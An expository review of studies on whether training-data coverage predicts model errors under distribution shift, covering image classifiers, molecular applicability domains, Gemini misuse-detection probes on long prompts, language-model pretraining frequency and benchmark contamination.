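A statistical test can show that inputs have changed without showing whether the model now makes more errors. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, studied both questions with two image collections, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They trained a classifier on unaltered images, then changed the test images by different amounts. The best detection method compared the classifier's output probabilities on the unaltered and altered images. The table shows this method's detection rate for some of the changes. Each rate is based on 30 trials, covering every combination of two collections, three shares of affected images and five random splits.

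| Change to the test images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Strong rotation, movement and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Fewer images of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The test allowed a false alarm rate of 5%, so even with 10,000 images it detected weak noise little more often than chance would.

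Only some of the detected shifts reduced accuracy. When the researchers applied medium rotation, movement and zoom to the digits, accuracy fell further as the share of altered images grew. A third collection contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. The researchers trained a classifier on views between 0 and 175 degrees and tested it on views between 180 and 355 degrees. The shift tests clearly detected the change, but accuracy did not suffer. If two photographs count as similar only when they show an object from nearly the same angle, coverage was close to zero, and a low-coverage warning would have been false. The training data still showed each object from many other angles, which was evidently enough for the classifier to recognize it.

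The tests also detected a shift between the training and test images in the digit collection's standard split, which is supposed to be random. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes, because the sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in ten billion, but the shift was harmless.

Rabanser and colleagues needed some labels to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They trained a second classifier to separate old inputs from new ones, labelled the inputs it most confidently classified as new, and checked the original classifier's answers on those. They report that this approximated accuracy on the new inputs well, using only one label for every 100 to 1,000 inputs.

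The approximation may be worse when only part of the traffic has changed. In the help-desk example, the second classifier would be most confident about pasted logs, where accuracy is 70%, compared with 89.4% on all live traffic. The method would correctly identify the messages where accuracy is lower but overstate the overall drop in accuracy.

### One shift, many models

Coverage compares training data with live inputs, so two models trained on the same data normally get the same coverage figure, even though their accuracy after a shift can differ. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and scored them on pairs of test sets, one with the same mix as the training data and one with a shift. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

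The points usually fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models that classify small photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. For 162 models that classify satellite images, it explained 98.4% when the test images came from later years. For wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, it explained 88% among models pretrained on a large image collection, but only 54% among the others.

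A model's position on the line therefore depends on its ordinary held-out score. The shift determines where the line lies, and an operator needs labelled examples from after the shift to locate the line. Coverage might help explain why one shift reduces accuracy more than another, but it cannot explain differences between models trained on the same data.

Miller and colleagues also trained models on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of the photographs. Accuracy fell on both test sets, but the models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies. A smaller random sample reduces coverage everywhere, but the held-out score already reflects that loss, so a separate coverage figure would have added little.

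The pattern did not hold for tissue images from breast cancer patients. The researchers trained models on images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another, where staining and imaging methods differed. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after they averaged ten training runs for each model. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced the spread but did not remove it.

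Accuracy on held-out data can also be negatively correlated with accuracy after a shift, so that models with better held-out scores tend to do worse after it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when noisy data is combined with features that have nothing to do with the correct answer.

These experiments mostly keep the correct answer for each image fixed, which is the most favourable case for coverage. Tabular data is often less favourable. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the most common natural shift in the tabular datasets they studied was concept shift, where the correct answer for a given input changes. Comparing inputs cannot measure the resulting loss in performance, so success on image benchmarks is weak evidence that coverage would predict errors on credit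 or census records.

### Distance to known molecules

Chemists have long used distance from the training data to decide when to trust a model. They call the set of molecules a model can handle its applicability domain. A single unusual molecule can distort the distance to the nearest neighbour, so *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) uses the average distance to the eight nearest training molecules.

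Such measures assume that molecules with similar structures have similar properties. Well-known exceptions, called activity cliffs, occur where a small change in structure causes a large change in a molecule's effect. A molecule at an activity cliff may have many close neighbours in the training data whose effects are all very different from its own, which can lead a model to the wrong prediction.

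*Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory Provide Efficient Geometry-Aware Measures* (2026) tests the link between distance and error on seven prediction tasks. The researchers ranked held-out molecules by distance to the nearest training molecule, then tracked how the error accumulated as they included more distant ones. They repeated this with four fingerprints, which are lists of numbers that describe a molecule. Their own fingerprint gave the largest reduction in error among the nearest molecules in five of the seven tasks. They describe the benefit for this purpose as modest, though, and a different fingerprint did best in the other two tasks. (The paper uses "coverage" for the share of test molecules that remain after the most distant ones are left out, which is a different quantity from coverage by the training data.)

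An alternative is to measure how densely the training data surrounds a new input. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) does this with a kernel density estimate, which adds up the similarity between the input and the training examples. An input belongs to the domain if its density is above a cut-off. The researchers fit the cut-off to examples labelled as inside or outside the domain, so the method needs those labels before it can flag an input.

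Low coverage predicts larger errors on average, but it often fails to predict the error for a single molecule. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) gives an example in which predictions are generally more accurate for inputs that score 0.1 to 0.3 on a distance measure than for inputs that score 0.6 to 0.7. Even so, some predictions in the first group have larger errors than some in the second.

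The nearer set may even contain most of the serious errors. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new molecules are close to the training data and 10% of their predictions are badly wrong, compared with 30% for the 100 distant molecules. Distance correctly predicts which set has the higher error rate, but 90 of the 120 bad predictions are for close molecules.

Models with equal coverage can also differ in accuracy. *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models* (2023) compares models trained on three sets of molecules, two of them larger and more varied than the third. The researchers varied the size of each model's domain and counted the test molecules inside it. When the three domains contained the same number of test molecules, the two models with more training data were generally much more accurate. The domains did not contain the same molecules, however,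 so some of the gap may come from differences in how hard the molecules were to predict.

### Errors in well-covered regions

Activity cliffs are one case of a wider problem, since nearby training examples may have different labels in other kinds of data too. Shahbazi and Asudeh illustrate this with artificial data in which three classes form overlapping clusters. They counted a point as covered if at least 50 training examples lay within 0.08 of it. The covered region included the borders between the classes, where predictions are unreliable. They map only one dataset and give no error rates, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

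Their own scores combine the probability that a point is poorly represented with the probability that its neighbours disagree. The "weak" score is high if either probability is high, and the "strong" score multiplies the two. For an isolated point with a 90% probability of poor representation and a 10% probability of disagreement, the weak score is 0.91 and the strong score is 0.09.

In one test, the researchers drew a cat-shaped class boundary and trained a simple classifier on data from part of the space. They measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. F1 was close to zero among points with a strong score between 0.5 and 0.6, so the classifier failed almost completely where poor representation and disagreement occurred together. However, the test points were spread evenly over the whole space, and live traffic would contain far fewer points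 in the space's empty corners.

### Detectors trained on short prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested the effect of a gap they deliberately left in the training data. They wanted to detect prompts that ask the language model Gemini for help with hacking. Their detectors are probes, small classifiers that use the numbers Gemini computes internally as it processes a prompt.

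Training on long prompts takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained most of the probes on short ones. They also set each probe's alarm threshold without using any long prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words), which they made by combining short requests with the contents of software repositories.

| Probe design | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
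|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention-weighted average, long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

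The first design weights every token equally. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes about 0.01% of the average, and the harmless code contributes nearly all the rest. Attention weighting gives some tokens more weight than others, but the probe still missed 88% of the harmful long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues solved most of the problem by changing the probe's design. The fourth probe in the table calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This prevents the surrounding code from diluting a harmful request, and misses fell to 3.0% even though the training data still contained no long prompts.

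Taking the highest score creates a different risk, because a long prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose each token in a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe. The chance of a false alarm would be 0.01% for a prompt of 100 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. A version of the third design with 20 separate scores flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Scoring windows instead of single tokens kept false alarms low, presumably because one odd token has less effect on an average of ten.

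Adding long prompts to the training data also reduced the attention probe's miss rate, from 87.9% to 1.3%, at 22 times the cost of training on short prompts. The researchers used the same probe design with and without the long prompts and tested both versions on the same prompts, so the missing training data explains nearly all of the original failure.

The five designs trained only on short prompts all had zero coverage of long prompts, but their miss rates ranged from 0.4% to 99.1%. A coverage warning would have been right about the two averaging designs. It could not have shown that the other three would still find nearly all harmful requests, or that the main danger for one of those three was false alarms.

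### Adding data near the test inputs

Comparing models trained on different data tests coverage more directly than comparing one model's accuracy on different inputs. Chang and colleagues did this with their method for choosing driving data. The method uses language models to describe video clips in short statements, such as that a pedestrian is crossing the road. It then picks clips one at a time to make each statement about as common in the chosen clips as it is in unlabelled recordings from the test setting.

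The researchers compared this with random selection and with two methods that aim for variety within the pool of available clips. They trained a driving model three times on each method's selection, using the same amount of data for every method, and averaged its scores in a simulated test. The mismatch column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the selected clips and the test recordings have the same mix of statements.

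| Selection method | Coverage | Mismatch | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.67 | 0.60 | 20.2 |
| Variety (Coreset) | 0.72 | 0.34 | 23.6 |
| Variety (SSE) | 0.72 | 0.34 | 23.5 |
| Match to test recordings | 0.80 | 0.15 | 24.4 |

Driving scores rose with coverage, but not proportionally. The first five points of coverage came with a 3.5-point increase in score, and the next eight with only 0.8. With half as much data, the matching method scored 20.6 and Coreset 20.8. A training set selected by hand, using labels, scored 24.7.

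A closer match was not always better either. When Chang and colleagues gave extra weight to rare statements, the mismatch rose from 0.15 to 0.21, but the driving score also rose, from 24.4 to 26.2. The test scenes came from a benchmark of deliberately difficult situations, and rare situations may need more examples than their share of traffic suggests. Much larger mismatches did lower the score, and the worst variant, with a mismatch of 1.19, scored 16.6.

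*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) developed an explicit coverage score for a different problem. Researchers can sometimes find a direction in a language model's internal activations that controls a behaviour, such as refusing a request. To transfer such a direction to a second model, Armstrong and colleagues ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's.

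The map is reliable only along directions in which the activations vary across those prompts. The coverage score measures how much of the transferred direction meets that condition:

Coverage score = length of the direction after shrinking its uncovered parts / original length

The shrinking factor for each part of the direction is v / (v + λ), where v is how much the prompts vary along that part and λ is a constant from the fitting procedure. For example, if a direction of length 1 has perpendicular parts of length 0.8 and 0.6, and the prompts vary strongly along the first part but not at all along the second, the score is 0.8.

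If the two models' activations correspond linearly, the score c also limits the expected angle θ between the transferred direction and the second model's own:

sin θ ≤ κ × √(1 − c²)

Here κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. With a score of 0.8, the angle is at most 37 degrees if κ is 1, and at most 64 degrees if κ is 1.5.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the coverage score on 11 models and more than 16,000 transfers. They measured recovery, the share of the second model's own effect that the transferred direction reproduced. The rank correlation between coverage and recovery was between 0.67 and 0.71 for three tasks and 0.45 for the fourth, classifying the sentiment of reviews. For refusal, the relationship was close to a threshold, with recovery averaging 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8.

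Adding a little relevant data made a large difference. With a map fitted to 5,400 ordinary questions, the refusal direction achieved 54% of the effect of the second model's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%.

How resemblance was defined mattered here too. The ordinary questions included 600 from a set of science questions called ARC, but a direction for picking correct answers to ARC questions recovered only 16% of its effect. That direction works on a question followed by a possible answer, and the 600 examples contained only questions. Counting ARC questions would therefore have suggested good coverage, even though question-and-answer examples were missing from this set.

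The study measures how well a tool transfers between models, not how accurate a model is on live traffic. With the prompts fixed, the coverage score had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how well refusal transferred between pairs of models, because κ differs between pairs. This limit applies to any measure based on data alone.

### Separating coverage from difficulty

Poorly covered inputs are often hard for other reasons. In the help-desk example, the classifier gets 80% of Spanish messages right after training on 500 of them. The company cannot tell whether the classifier needs more Spanish examples or the Spanish messages describe more complicated problems. To find out, it could retrain the classifier with 1,000 more Spanish messages and test it on the same Spanish messages as before. If accuracy rises to 92%, the shortage of examples was a large part of the cause. If it stays at 80%,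 the messages are probably hard for some other reason.

Kramár and colleagues also tested full language models on the detection task, giving them written instructions instead of training a probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, missed 11% of the harmful short prompts and 55% of the long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of the short prompts and 6% of the long ones. A gap in the probes' training data can't explain the smaller model's failures, so the long prompts for Gemini were also difficult in themselves, at least for some models.

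Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tried to control coverage precisely in computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains two spheres, and the task is to infer the direction from which a camera views them. Ding trained linear readouts on the internal features of eight existing vision models, using cameras on six circular paths. For comparison, Ding trained three decoders on measurements of the visible geometry. One used only the spheres, and the other two also used their shadows.

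The test cameras followed new paths. A test view counted as covered if its camera was within 0.25 units of a training camera and as uncovered if it was at least 0.5 units away, where one unit is the distance between the spheres. The table gives the average error for some of the methods. Random guessing would produce an error of 90 degrees.

| Source of the features | Covered views | Uncovered views |
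|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.1° | 6.2° |
| DINOv2 | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| PixArt-α | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| Measured geometry, small neural network | 2.4° | 63.4° |
| Measured geometry without shadows, linear decoder | 9.3° | 101.6° |

The readout from MAE remained useful outside the range of the training cameras, while the small neural network failed. Testing only on covered views would not have revealed this difference. Coverage here refers to the images used to train the readouts, but as Ding points out, the vision models' own training data may well have contained similar viewpoints.

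The result depended on the objects. When Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders, or with cubes aligned with the pair, the readouts from PixArt-α and DINOv2 also failed on uncovered views. The visible top of a cylinder changes with the camera's elevation as well as its direction, and every uncovered view had an elevation missing from training views with a similar direction. Distance from the training cameras and unfamiliar elevation therefore always occurred together, and Ding concludes that the experiment cannot separate their effects. A test that varied elevation and distance independently could separate them.

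Experiments that change the training data while keeping the test inputs the same avoid much of this problem. The comparison between Kramár and colleagues' two attention probes does this. So do Chang and colleagues' comparisons of selection methods, although clips that resemble difficult test scenes may also be more useful for training in general. Studies of molecular distance usually compare different molecules, so part of the extra error on distant ones may come from unusual chemistry that would be hard to predict even with more data.

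### When coverage ranks groups correctly

Coverage should be most useful for predicting which group of inputs has the higher error rate when the comparison is for one model, on one task, with similarly difficult inputs. In Ding's experiment with spheres, both geometric decoders in the table and the readouts from all eight vision models made larger errors on the uncovered views. The size of the increase was unpredictable, ranging from 2 degrees for PixArt-α to 92 degrees for the linear decoder without shadow measurements.

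The ranking does not hold when the models also differ. That linear decoder was less accurate on covered views than seven of the eight vision models were on uncovered ones. A company that chose between two classifiers by how well their training data covered live traffic could therefore pick the worse one.

Because test sets differ in difficulty, a single model can score lower on the one with higher coverage. Chang and colleagues added test cities one at a time. For the first city, 732 of the selected clips closely resembled a test scene, compared with 355 for the second. Yet after the same round of training, the driving score was 21.9 in the first city and 38.1 in the second. The counts are only a rough guide because the cities may have different numbers of test scenes, but they would have ranked the two cities in the wrong order.

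Whether low coverage predicts errors can also depend on which errors are counted. The Gemini probe that scored ten-token windows missed a smaller share of harmful requests in long prompts than in short ones, but it raised more false alarms on long prompts. The researchers used different harmful requests for the two tests, which may explain part of the difference in misses. The harmless long prompts reused requests from the short test, so the rise in false alarms is easier to attribute to length.

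Coverage predicts errors best when the measure of similarity to the training data reflects what the model needs to generalise. Camera angle was a poor measure for recognising the 100 photographed objects, and the number of ARC questions was a poor measure for transferring an answer-picking direction. In both cases, the researchers could see the mismatch only after measuring performance.

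## Studies linking pre-training data to what models get right

In most of those experiments, the researchers could inspect the training data and decide what to leave out. This is much harder with large language models and image models, because their first stage of training, called pre-training, uses enormous collections of text or images from the web. Almost any live input resembles something in these collections, so researchers count how often the relevant material occurs and check whether models make more errors where it is rare.

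### Wording, facts and skills

Counting how often facts appear in pre-training data is slow. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, needed about three weeks on a 128-core machine to identify the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text. Most developers also keep their corpora secret. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses a separate web corpus as a stand-in, but notes that developers often give extra weight to curated sources, so counts from the web may misstate what a model saw. Rankings are more dependable than counts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five open corpora by how many relevant documents each contained for a set of trivia questions, and every pair had a rank correlation of at least 0.87, so a fact that is rare in one of these corpora is usually rare in the others.

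Researchers also have to decide what kind of similarity to count. Shared wording is the easiest kind to measure and the least informative. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), one web corpus contained 99.99% of the vocabulary in the easier ARC science questions, and a model trained on it scored 73.65%. The same model trained on another corpus with the same coverage scored 70.20%. Word coverage was almost complete in both cases, so it could not explain the wrong answers or the gap between the scores.

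For factual questions, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. When the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either name alone did not correlate with accuracy. A corpus can contain thousands of pages about Florence but almost nothing about Dante's birth.

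Skills are the hardest to count in training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, treat a training example as equivalent to a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. For example, one of their pairs is two programs that flatten a nested list but differ in wording and code. To find such pairs, they searched for similar embeddings and asked a language model to judge the matches. They had the resources to search only 1% of the pre-training data of Olmo 3, a language model with a public training corpus, but they searched all the data from its later training stages.

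### Counting occurrences

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public corpus. They gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. The multiplication problems paired a number below 100 with one from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of them right. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems whose first number was among the most common 10% than on those whose first number was among the rarest 10%. On addition problems, overall accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points.

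Even the "rare" numbers appeared in the corpus millions of times. All of them would have met any plausible minimum count for being covered, so coverage would have been 100% on a task the model mostly failed.

Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the gap, and their study does not show that it did. Other explanations are possible, since round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply. The gap also disappeared when the model had apparently learned a rule. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and GPT-J, given eight worked examples, got 99.6% of these conversions right, with no difference between common and rare numbers.

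Kandpal and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around 10 pre-training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. Accuracy rose roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, so the same gain that takes 90 more documents starting from 10 takes 9,000 more starting from 1,000.

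The document counts are rough. When the researchers read 300 of the matched documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it, so a count of 10 may mean only about three documents that can answer the question. The researchers also discarded questions with no matching documents, since these probably reflected errors in identifying names, so the results do not cover facts that are entirely absent from the training data.

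Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, extended the method to images. They studied 24 image generators and ten versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify an image by comparing it with written labels. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test datasets. They counted a training example towards a concept only if the concept appeared in the caption and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. Checking both matters because in 5% to 36% of the image–caption pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

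Performance followed a log-linear trend:

Accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples of the concept)

Here b is the gain in accuracy from a tenfold increase in examples. If 1,000 examples of a concept gave 40% accuracy and 10,000 gave 50%, the trend would require 100,000 for 60% and a million for 70%. The trend has no step at which a concept becomes "covered", so any minimum an operator chooses is arbitrary.

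More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, including wormsnakes and tropical kingbirds, and ran 40 CLIP models on it. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, although the gap seemed smaller for larger models. Some of the gap may come from the concepts themselves, since it is harder to tell a tropical kingbird from similar birds than to recognise a goldfish.

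### Removing the relevant data

Deleting data and retraining the model is a stronger test of cause. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus. They sampled 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained a new model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many such documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, which both answered badly.

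The deletion experiment is good evidence that models learn facts from the documents that contain them, but it has limits. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, which made the new model slightly worse in general, and the researchers report results only for the affected questions. Accuracy could also drop further on questions where it started high. The experiment is least informative about the rare facts that a coverage warning would flag, because the original model's accuracy on them was already low.

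The researchers also checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents. Difficulty therefore does not seem to explain the models' poor results on these questions, although looking up an answer is a different task from remembering it.

The effect of removing training images on CLIP's accuracy depended on which images the researchers removed. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. CLIP correctly classified 35% of test sketches that had no close match in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there. To test whether close matches caused the high accuracy, the researchers found each sketch's nearest neighbour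 in ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch than that neighbour.

The researchers removed close matches to the test sketches from CLIP's training data. This took out 8.3 million of about 201 million images, but accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right. The researchers concluded that close matches could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

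A year later, much of the same group challenged that conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and found around 11 million renditions still in the pruned data. The earlier study had deleted sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but had left sketches of other animals, from which CLIP could learn what sketches look like.

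The researchers then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all photographs, and compared it with versions trained on the same number of images with renditions included:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

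When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. Replacing some of the training photographs with renditions restored it, so the missing renditions were the cause. Both studies tested coverage, but with different measures of resemblance. CLIP could do without training images that closely matched the test sketches, but it needed examples of the general style.

Udandarao and colleagues also retrained a model after deleting the 50 million images most similar to the test sets. Accuracy dropped, but the log-linear trend remained, so near-copies do not explain the trend. Common and rare concepts may still differ in other ways.

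Models can also handle combinations that are missing from the training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on images whose objects all appeared in the training data, but never together. CLIP found the right image for a caption nearly as often as it did for familiar combinations. Set difference combinatorial coverage would count all of these new combinations as gaps.

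Accuracy depended instead on how common each object was on its own. The researchers combined the counts using the geometric mean, which gives a rare object a large influence. If one object has a million examples and another has 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. Some of the "missing" combinations may have been present, because an object counted only if the caption mentioned it. A photograph of a dog beside a bicycle captioned "my dog" would not count as containing both.

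### Facts in other languages

Researchers have used open corpora to repeat the counting studies in more detail. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact in each language, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93.

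The count was a weaker guide to individual facts. For each language, the researchers chose the minimum count that best separated correct answers from wrong ones:

| Language | Best minimum | Facts classified correctly | Correct answers below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Ukrainian | 385 | 79% | 248 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

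OLMo answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so expecting every answer to be right would have been almost as accurate as the rule, which scored 82%. In Arabic, nearly all of the rule's mistakes were facts that the model recalled despite a low count. The best minimum ranged from 12 to 3,485 documents, so a minimum that works in one language may be useless in another. Some of this variation comes from the counting method, which does not distinguish English documents containing "France" and "Paris" from French ones.

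Liu and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to transfer from English. A fact that is rare in Arabic text may be common in English text, and the model can sometimes use what it learned there. This transfer worked mainly for names and for questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is on. Counting only documents in the user's language would therefore underestimate coverage for these questions, and counting all languages together would overestimate it for many others.

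The study provides little evidence about languages with very little online text. Most of its 12 languages are well represented on the web, though Ukrainian has much less text in the corpus than some of the others. Transfer may be weaker for languages that the model can barely read or write.

### Reasoning and search

Recent models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which can compensate for low coverage when a familiar kind of problem appears in an unfamiliar setting. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), 99.9% of the pre-training problems came from one setting and 0.1% from another, and both required the same logic and arithmetic. After further training, the models handled the rare setting well, even when that training included few or no examples of it.

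Reasoning helps much less with facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) explains this with "arbitrary facts", such as a person's birthday, which nobody can work out from general patterns. If a model learned nothing about the birthday in training, each of 365 dates is about equally likely, and reasoning for longer doesn't improve its roughly one in 365 chance of being right. For current models, low coverage of a fact therefore predicts errors better than low coverage of a setting in which familiar skills apply.

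More documents on a subject can make a model's answer more one-sided. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tests models on subjects for which reliable sources give two different accounts. When the more common account was one standard deviation more frequent in the web corpus, models were about 14 percentage points more likely to recall only that account. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review work on rare, specialised, cultural and recent knowledge in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They conclude that models still fail in these areas and that researchers still understand the failures poorly.

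A model with a search tool can look up facts it did not learn. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by a keyword search. Accuracy rose however often a fact appeared in the pre-training data, and it rose most for rare facts. When they supplied the correct paragraph instead, accuracy was higher for rare facts than for common ones. The search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for rare facts, so accuracy with search still depended somewhat on frequency.

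When a system can search documents, those documents matter more than its training corpus, so an operator who measures only the training data could raise many false alarms. These experiments used a basic search method and models with at most 20 billion parameters, so they do not show how much a fact's frequency in the training data still matters for current models with search.

### Leaked test questions

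All of these studies measure accuracy on test questions, some of which may have leaked into the training data. Leaked questions appear well covered, and models usually answer them correctly. Leaks can therefore strengthen the measured link between coverage and accuracy without showing that models can handle new questions of the same kind.

Developers usually remove training text that matches a test question word for word, but this misses equivalent questions that are worded differently. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one equivalent training example for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems they checked from the programming contest site CodeForces. When they ran these examples through filters that several AI developers have described, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. One of Olmo 3's later training sets also contained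 exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from the logic benchmark ZebraLogic, an error its developers have since fixed.

The researchers split 250 reasoning puzzles from the MuSR benchmark into two halves. They wrote four new versions of each of the 125 puzzles in the first half and mixed these 500 examples into a training set of 10,000. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the second half than the same models trained without the new versions. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without them got worse.

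The researchers describe this amount of leakage as realistic, but they estimated it from MBPP, whose simple tasks are common online. They found no equivalents of the MuSR puzzles in the Olmo 3 data they searched. The result is therefore an estimate of how much scores would rise if a benchmark like MuSR had leaked as widely as MBPP.

The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on examples that were not equivalent to the MuSR puzzles but had the closest embeddings to them. Accuracy on the puzzles was 65% to 69%, compared with 66% without this training. Training on rewritten versions of half the puzzles raised accuracy on the other half to about 86%. A coverage measure based on embeddings could count both kinds of example as similar to the puzzles, although only the rewritten versions helped.

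Equivalent examples can also teach a skill that is useful on other tasks. Training Olmo 3 on rewritten MBPP tasks raised its score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%. Training it on exact copies of the MBPP tasks raised its accuracy on those tasks by 17 points but lowered its HumanEval score to 49%.

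## Estimating live accuracy with few or no labels

Coverage does not measure how the model handles live inputs, but other methods estimate its live accuracy. Some use only the model's outputs on unlabelled traffic, which saves labelling work but requires assumptions that nobody can fully check without labels. Others also use a small number of live labels.

### Confidence thresholds

Most classifiers assign a probability to the class they choose, called the confidence. The simplest estimate of live accuracy is the average confidence on live traffic. This estimate is often too high, because neural networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Garg and colleagues found that it was wrong by an average of 34 percentage points on satellite images. Adjusting the confidences using held-out data reduced the average error to 13 points.

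Their own method, average thresholded confidence, replaces the average with a cut-off:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled held-out data.
2. Find the confidence threshold that puts the same share of held-out inputs below it.
3. Run the model on live inputs. The share below the threshold is the estimated live error rate.

Suppose the help-desk classifier gets 54 of 1,000 held-out messages wrong, and 54 of those 1,000 messages have a confidence below 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62. If 106 of 1,000 live messages fall below it, the estimated live error is 10.6%.

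Some of the 54 messages below the threshold may have been answered correctly. If 30 are wrong and 24 are right, another 24 wrong answers lie above the threshold. The correct answers with low confidence cancel out the mistakes with high confidence, and the live estimate is accurate only if the two also cancel out in live traffic.

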